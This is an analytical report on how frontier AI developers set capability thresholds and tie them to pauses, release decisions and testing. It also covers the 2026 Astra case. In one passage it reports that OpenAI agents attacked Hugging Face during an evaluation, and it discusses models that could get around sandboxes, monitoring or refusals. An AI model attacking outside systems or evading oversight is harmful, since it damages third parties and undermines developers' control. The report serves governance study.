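# Using capability thresholds to decide on release, withdrawal and pauses in frontier AI development

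## What capability thresholds are and what they can trigger

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer has said it will act. The standard example is a language model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, answering questions and correcting mistakes as an expert would. Many more people could then attempt an attack. A developer that sets a threshold at this point promises to test its models for the ability and, if it finds it, to take steps it has already named. It might add safeguards and continue, restrict who can use the model, decide not to release it, withdraw it after release, or stop developing it.

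Developers set out their thresholds, and the steps tied to them, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day.) Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers the policies most often covered were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

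A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, including things it has been trained to refuse. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge, and a user may find a prompt that gets around the refusal, known as a jailbreak. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can remove the refusals entirely with further training. Crossing a threshold therefore obliges the developer to have safeguards strong enough for that capability. A model with such safeguards may still be fit for release, and harsher steps apply when the developer lacks them.

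### Capability, compute and risk

People also set thresholds on compute and on risk, which are easy to confuse with capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can work it out before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. In version 2.2 of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic used compute to help decide when to test a model. The policy required a new full assessment after either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more calculation) since the last one, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. What Anthropic had to do after the assessment depended on the model's capabilities.

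A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Whether it is crossed depends on many factors outside the model, such as how many people want to build a weapon, how hard the materials are to get, and how well the safeguards work. Risk thresholds address what people ultimately care about, but risk is hard to measure. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), well-grounded numbers may be out of reach until systems that clearly pose the risk already exist, and agreement on how to manage it could take decades, as it has in other industries. Developers do make estimates. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

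Capability thresholds are a substitute for risk thresholds, with the advantage that developers can test a model for an ability today. Somebody still has to judge how much danger the ability adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that several experts raised this difficulty in discussions linked to the AI Action Summit in France. Rule-makers have mostly accepted capability thresholds as a substitute. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. California's Senate Bill 53 likewise requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

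### Where in a model's life the actions apply

A model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict enormous amounts of data. Nobody outside the company has access yet, but someone could steal the weights. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government says that for some models, possession alone is a danger. The action available at this stage is a pause, a temporary stop in which the developer delays the training run or halts it partway. To inform this decision, the paper suggests testing earlier or similar models before the run starts and the new model at fixed checkpoints during it.

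Developers can also pause without having crossed a capability threshold. Mathur (2026) reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had raised the standard of safety and security it wanted to meet before starting.

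The next stage of training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from rewards for completed tasks. Many of these tasks involve running code or using software tools, so a model with strong hacking skills could do damage during training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI did this because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and because it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber abilities, the higher of the two capability levels in its framework.

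A company's staff usually use a model before it is released to the public. At this stage, the developer can limit who may run the model, which tools it can use, and whether it can reach the internet. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use internet-capable tools. It later opened a narrower and more secure route, and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model could advance from one to the next. This change matters because if the only review comes before public release, a model can spend months inside the company with wide access and no review.

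Developers have the most choices when deciding on release. They can withhold the model, offer it to a few vetted users, or offer it widely with its riskiest functions switched off. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. The UK paper advises developers to begin with small or reversible releases, so that they notice harm while they can still limit it. Publishing the weights is neither small nor reversible. Once outsiders have copies, they can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model.

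If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can revisit the release decision later. Updates, new tools or web access may push a released model over a threshold it had been safely under, so the UK paper recommends regular testing after release. If the results are bad, the developer can strengthen safeguards, temporarily limit access, or roll the release back. Withdrawing a model hurts customers who have built products on it, and the paper suggests warning them beforehand that this could happen. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for replacing the model with one below the threshold if milder measures were not enough.

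The more dangerous a capability is, the earlier a developer must act. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High level, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that ties a threshold to an action. If a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, made the public case for it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

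Karnofsky called the ability that triggers the commitment a "tripwire". In his weapons example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. Both are necessary because refusals give no protection once the weights are stolen. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

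Karnofsky's main argument is that a conditional promise lets people adopt a policy without first agreeing on how near such dangers are. People in AI disagree sharply about this, and settling the matter would take a long time. Someone who expects a weapons-capable model next year and someone who expects none for decades can both sign the promise, since the sceptic believes the condition will stay unmet and expects to give up little. By contrast, the later Carnegie paper mentions a proposal to delay AI development until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance, which would require the sceptic to accept a delay now. Karnofsky also saw practical benefits. Companies would know which safeguards they had to build and by when, and governments could see the rules tried out before writing any of them into law.

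The argument is good, but it deals with only one kind of disagreement. Two people can accept the conditional and still disagree about whether a given test result satisfies it, or which weapons are bad enough to count. Karnofsky conceded something close to this when he wrote that whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on the details. For his example, he simply assumed a version in which they did. Another problem is that sceptics can readily sign a promise they doubt they will ever have to keep. If they do have to keep it, they face its full consequences for the first time, probably when they have a finished model and competitors are close behind.

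Timing is also a difficulty, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model has it, and the safeguards may take months to build. Karnofsky accepted that a developer would probably have to pause at the first warning signs, before the model reached the tripwire. The UK paper describes a similar remedy, "buffer" thresholds, which are set low so that a developer acts before a model reaches the level that matters.

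### From a proposal to company policy

METR dates the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and governments took up the idea within weeks. On 27 October, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government released *Emerging processes*. Leading companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request. The accompanying announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described a practice in which companies state in advance the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow or pause their work.

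The UK paper set out options for companies and said that readers should not take it as government policy that must be enacted. It still set a demanding standard for a good threshold, which was that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model had met it. The paper acknowledged that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a full set of such thresholds, and advised companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings alongside the planned tests.

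Companies made a firmer commitment at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when sixteen of them, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework defining when severe risks would become intolerable and how it would keep risks below that threshold. Under the strongest clause, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, Emerging Technology Observatory copy).

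The Seoul text is broad and leaves companies a lot of discretion. Its thresholds are limits on risk, and each company sets its own and judges whether its mitigations are enough. The UK government said only that companies would take input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' frameworks were due by early 2025, but in December of that year METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

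METR's comparison from the same month gives the best count of what the published policies contain. Nine of the twelve policies have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, the coding start-up Magic and NVIDIA have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. Not all of these conditions depend on capability thresholds, since METR found no such thresholds in the policies of Naver and NVIDIA.

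The count also groups together statements that differ widely. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but the passage METR quotes doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. Naver acknowledges that "in theory" there may be systems it should not deploy. For Google DeepMind, METR cites the same passage under both headings. That passage describes when a risk counts as acceptable, so readers have to infer the duty to stop. Anthropic's entry, one of the most explicit, is now out of date. METR used version 2.2, and in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

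## Writing the threshold and the action it triggers

To write a threshold, a developer chooses a harm to prevent, lists the steps an attacker (or the model, acting alone) would need to take to cause it, and looks for the step where most attempts would fail today. If AI help could get people past that step, the ability to give that help becomes the threshold, and the developer attaches an action to it. For example, the central table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs each capability level with a harm and a response.

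### A biological example

OpenAI starts from "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack with a dangerous pathogen could cause such harm. OpenAI then asks whether it can trace a plausible path from the model to the harm and measure the ability involved. It also asks whether people could have done the same thing with 2021 tools, and whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

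The answers to these questions determine which dangers get a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework because it judged that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. After the change, no persuasion test result could delay a release under the framework.

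OpenAI's biology tests follow five stages: having the idea, acquiring materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it and releasing it. A novice with published instructions can still get stuck when laboratory work goes wrong, and would normally need an expert to find the fault. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, includes accurate troubleshooting among its examples of dangerous help, along with detailed advice that a non-specialist would struggle to find in manuals or on the open internet.

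A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so help that only a trained virologist could use doesn't count. New pathogens fall under the Critical level. The 2021 baseline includes search engines but not today's chatbots. The threshold doesn't quantify "meaningful", so somebody will have to judge whether the help qualifies.

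At this level, OpenAI must protect the model's weights to what it calls a High standard and have equally strong safeguards against misuse before release.

The size of the harm affects the wording of a threshold less than one might expect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes among the harms that count a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than thousands of deaths. Yet OpenAI describes the framework's middle and top tiers for biological weapons in practically the same words as High and Critical. This is understandable, since a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or many thousands. But it also means that OpenAI set the threshold by describing a kind of help that worried it, rather than by calculating from the harm.

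### How the companies pair levels with actions

OpenAI has promised to replace the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach covering training as well as deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the document OpenAI planned to rewrite dates mostly from 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November, so the definitions in the table below come from version 2 (April 2025).

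Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and had reached its eighth, version 3.3, by May 2026. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards, such as ASL-3, when a model crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 rewrote the policy around published safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. The policy still has capability thresholds, including one for AI research, which version 3.1 clarified, and one for making novel chemical or biological weapons, which version 3.3 revised. Version 3.1's only statement on pausing is that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

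Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its September 2025 framework pairs them with security levels and requires a review of the safety case before release. Meta's February 2025 framework uses the same terms as OpenAI's, "high" and "critical", but gives blunter instructions for what to do at each threshold. In August 2025, xAI set a limit on how often its model may answer dangerous requests.

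| Company and version | Level or threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High, biology and chemistry: helps novices create known threats | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before release |
| | Critical, biology and chemistry: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
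| | High, cyber: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| | Critical, cyber: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
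| | High, self-improvement: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security |
| | Critical, self-improvement: fully automates AI research, or achieves a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
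| | Fully automates entry-level AI research work | A written case identifying the risks from misaligned models and how Anthropic has reduced them |
| Anthropic, version 3.3 | Helps produce novel chemical or biological weapons; doubles the pace of AI progress | Risk Reports on deployed models; a pause at Anthropic's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Matching security; safety-case review before release and, for some AI research levels, before large-scale internal use |
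| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Do not release |
| | Critical: uniquely enables such an attack, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Condition for deployment |

xAI's number is the easiest in the table to check, but it measures something different from the others. A model can pass by refusing, however much it knows about weapons, so a pass offers no reassurance once someone has stolen the weights.

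### Why the lower level gates release

OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Critical capabilities open a new route with no ready precedent.

At OpenAI's High threshold, the danger grows with the number of people who can use the model. A model that could coach novices in biology can't coach the public while it stays inside the company, so its developer can keep training it as long as nobody steals it. This is why OpenAI requires strong security during development even at High.

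Withholding release gives much less protection at the Critical threshold. If a model can help an expert design a pathogen that kills millions, a single stolen copy may be enough to cause that harm. If it can break into hardened systems on its own, it could do so during a training run, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. Self-improvement is the clearest case, because the danger would come from the company's own use of the model for research.

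Developers also favour this arrangement because delaying a release loses them revenue, while halting development loses them research time as well. They therefore reserve a halt for the rarer and worse danger.

The table has an exception. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model at High in cyber. It reasoned that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

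The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, before OpenAI had designated any model Critical, which suggests that the exception was too narrow. OpenAI responded by requiring closer monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had assessed at High. In practice, this extended OpenAI's controls on development to models below Critical, the level at which the framework calls for them most strictly.

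### Capability or risk as the trigger

A developer could derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose 200 people a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. That gives 0.02 expected successes a year, or one every fifty years. If society will tolerate no more than one every ten years, a model must not raise each person's chance above 1 in 2,000. The developer would then work out what kind of help would raise the chance that far and set its threshold below that level of help.

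Nobody knows how many people would try, though. If the true number is 2,000, the attackers already exceed the limit without any AI, and the calculation leaves the developer no room for a model that helps them.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who work on AI governance, recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In their view, risk estimates could play a larger role as they become more reliable.

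The argument for using risk as the direct trigger is that it accounts for the factors that determine harm. Two equally capable models pose different dangers if one company has vetted its users and the other has published the weights. But a company that wants to release a model can lower its risk estimate by assuming fewer attackers or better policing, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong. A test of the model's capabilities leaves less room for such favorable assumptions.

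OpenAI uses both capability and risk. Once a model reaches High capability, the company asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic has moved further towards assessing risk with its Risk Reports. This gives a fuller picture of the danger, but readers have to take more judgements on trust.

### Automatic action or a required review

OpenAI's leaders decide whether a test result stops a release, though a developer could instead write a rule that a certain score stops it automatically. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group may decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper tests. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

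A review is useful because automated tests measure stand-ins for the ability that matters, and under an automatic rule a faulty test could stop a harmless model. But a review leaves the decision to people who are also responsible for the company's revenue, at the moment when stopping is most expensive. An automatic rule would protect them from that pressure, and customers and governments could predict its outcome.

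A developer can get much of the benefit of both by restricting the model automatically and requiring a review before lifting the restriction. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. It did not decide that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. If the first suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of some kinds of work.

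This order of events was sensible, but the framework's table did not require it. OpenAI says it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule that out. A firmer rule would require developers to do so whenever they have this doubt.

### A fixed line or one that moves

OpenAI measures three of its six thresholds against a fixed date. It compares the model with the tools available in 2021 for the High threshold in biology, and with AI research in 2024 for both self-improvement thresholds. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, every step might look small, but together the steps could take its models well past the ability it had set out to guard against.

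Thresholds measured against a fixed date also become outdated. Defenders have better tools than they had in 2021, and each year it gets harder to say how fast a team would have worked without AI. Since version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has therefore committed to re-evaluating its thresholds whenever it moves up to a new set of safeguards.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further and call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would presumably rise as people became more capable, perhaps with the help of AI. This fits their aim of keeping people in control, but nobody could say today what the limit would be in five years. For the dangers in the table, it seems better to keep the threshold ability fixed and update the safeguards as attackers and defenders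 improve.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

Holding back a dangerous model protects few people if a rival is already selling an equally dangerous one without safeguards. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm rigorously that the situation has changed. The company must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in a footnote, with a promise to press the US government for regulation if the company ever used it.

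The argument for such a clause is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Once a rival has released a model that is easy to misuse, strict safeguards elsewhere prevent little harm, and they can drive honest customers to that rival. A clause with published conditions is also better than a promise that everyone expects the company to break under pressure, because the public would at least be told.

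One argument against the clause is that a second unprotected model can still add to the danger, because it may be cheaper, better at one part of the task, or available where the first is not. The clause also makes each company's standard depend on the least careful competitor. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival, so it could not fall to the rival's level, but it could come very close, and a third company could then do the same. Each could truthfully say that its own step added little risk. OpenAI says it included the promise to avoid a race to the bottom, and the promise would probably slow one down.

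OpenAI may not need the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, without triggering the duty to announce an adjustment. A tighter draft would apply the clause's conditions wherever a rival's conduct affects the decision.

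### How the drafting goes wrong

Many of the words in these definitions are imprecise. A model can reach Critical in cyber in two ways, the first of which is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser and another that took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark test. OpenAI took the cautious reading and concluded that Astra had met the threshold. A company less willing to accept the consequences could have argued, consistently with the text, that two kinds of system are not "many".

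Anthropic's AI research threshold was also ambiguous. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These are very different, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Within six weeks, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

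The standard for safeguards can be just as loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found version 2 better structured than its predecessor, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so did not amount to much of a commitment. For example, in tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals. But the framework contains no figure to compare it with, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% is enough or whether 80% would have been.

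At Critical, the top level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. This is a reasonable rule for a model that does not yet exist, since the default is to stop. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, and in the same post described the safeguards the model needed and judged them sufficient for release. In effect, the company wrote the standard and assessed its own safeguards against it when the model was almost ready for customers. After its two-week pause, OpenAI had continued development on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large RL run it had been holding back. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had not yet confirmed the level and had set new security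 requirements before restarting the run. But if a halt applies only after the company confirms the level, and ends as soon as the company specifies its own safeguards, it may never stop any development.

Companies can also change a policy's requirements when they find them hard to meet. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. It had also failed to design one group of evaluations around the safety margin the policy called for, and explained that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. Both explanations are believable, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself.

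The change in version 2.2 is harder to defend because it took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard describes whom the company must be able to stop from stealing the weights. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who decided to steal the model for private reasons.

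Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been correcting a standard that was stricter than intended for ASL-3, and stopping a capable insider is very difficult for any company. But employees are among the people best placed to take the weights, and Anthropic reduced what it had to guard against just as the requirement was about to apply. Outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a drafting mistake or weakened a requirement it could not meet. A clause delaying any weakening of a safeguard until after the next major release would remove that doubt.

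## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

After setting a threshold, a developer has to find out which of its models have reached it. In biology, nobody can run the real test of watching a novice try to build a weapon with the model's help, so developers infer the answer from safer tasks. They choose when to test, draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, run quick automated tests, and call in experts if the results worry them. Then they write a finding for senior managers to sign.

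### When to test

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that go well beyond existing ones, even if only its own staff will use them. A released model needs new tests if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for example by letting customers train it further, or if an update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, the company tests a checkpoint during development.

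Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic first screened its models. A model needed no further testing if it was not notably more capable than the last fully assessed model. The responsible scaling officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment at any time, and Anthropic aimed to finish each one within about a month. Screening saves work on minor updates, but Anthropic measured progress across a broad set of tasks, so it might have missed a sudden jump in one narrow skill.

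### Drawing out the full ability

Since refusals can hide what a model knows, OpenAI and Anthropic both test versions that rarely refuse, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" models. OpenAI also uses the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. Anthropic assumed that attackers might find jailbreaks or steal the weights, and tried to match what a realistic attacker could do with expert prompting and further training.

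Testers can still miss something, since someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, the finished models, which had been trained to be harmless, scored higher on one long virology task than the helpful-only versions, which were meant to reveal the most capability. Anthropic would have underestimated its models on that task if it had tested only the helpful-only versions.

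### Showing an ability and ruling it out

Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds, rule-out and rule-in, and most are rule-out tests. A rule-out test sets a task that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, so a model that fails it is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It requires reliable performance on something close to the dangerous task and usually involves a trial with human participants, which makes it slower and more expensive.

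Passing a rule-out test is only weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses can't coach a novice through growing one, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to help when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI likewise says some of its own tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but can't establish that it is above it.

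A model that fails every trial of a task may still be able to do it some of the time. Suppose a model tries a hacking task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who made five attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit drops to about 3% after 100 straight failures and to about 1% after 300.

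The calculation also assumes that the tester's prompts and tools are as good as the attacker's. If they are worse, more attempts won't help.

One clear success shows that a model has an ability, as long as it didn't find the answer online or remember it from training. It doesn't show that the model can succeed reliably, which a threshold may require.

Published error margins can understate the uncertainty in a small test's results. OpenAI explains in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its usual method resamples the model's attempts at each problem. This accounts for chance variation between attempts, but not for variation from the choice of problems. The method works worst when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. If all 20 attempts failed, for example, every resample would contain only failures, and the margin of error would be zero.

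### From quick tests to experts

Automated tests come first because developers can run them on every model. Some have a single pass mark, and others have two cut-offs with an inconclusive range between them. In two long virology tasks that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, a score below 50% ruled the ability out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between meant that more evidence was needed.

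When the quick tests leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts probing the model, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside organisation. Anthropic had biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte question Claude Opus 4 over three days and report, without a set pass mark, whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Specialists can spot the step at which a plan would fail in practice, which a multiple-choice test can't do, but outsiders can't easily check their judgement.

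The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect sensitive information, it gives the company only high-level results and guidance.

Uplift trials, in which people attempt a planning task with or without the model, are the closest developers have come to testing whether a model would help someone cause biological harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one.

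### The margin and the burden of proof

Tests may understate a model's ability, which is another reason for a developer to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after further improvement, unless techniques available to a moderately resourced group advanced surprisingly fast. It also had to forecast how much scores would rise before the next full assessment. If a model was found to be just below a threshold, the responsible scaling officer could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic admitted that future improvement was very difficult to estimate and that its forecasts were informal.

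Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI's framework lacks this firmer rule, so OpenAI must decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic's rule is better, because a developer under pressure to release can easily persuade itself that an unclear result means the model is below the threshold.

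### Who signs the finding

OpenAI's staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who has final say within the group. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024 (OpenAI, *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments*, 2025), can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations.

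Anthropic's equivalent under version 2.2 was a Capability Report, in which the company had to argue that the threshold was far enough away. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the decision together. Before a release, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. They did not need the board's approval to release the model.

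Both arrangements make clear who is responsible. A chief executive who has signed a report can't later claim not to have known the results. But in both companies, the safety staff who advise on the decision work under the people who make it. OpenAI's board can overrule management, but it can use that power well only if the report it receives is candid.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In 2025 both companies treated a model as over the line in biology without having shown that it was.

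Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined whether the model required it. It had been preparing the safeguards since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged to be below the threshold but improving. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started early because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them in use. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

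The most informative evidence was an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Basic internet resources only | 25% ± 13% | |
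| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That was right, because the groups were small and a slightly different control score would have changed the result. If the control group's typical score were really 20%, and the Opus 4 group's still 63%, the uplift would be 3.15 times. The trial also could not have produced an uplift of 5 times, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4.

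Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of the long virology tasks, slightly above the rule-in mark, and 0.72 on the other. Both scores were based on its best work in five attempts. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, and some outside testers reported that the model behaved differently in kind from any they had tried. But every participant in the trial had at least one critical failure, and the specialists found errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic was confident only that the model did not need ASL-4.

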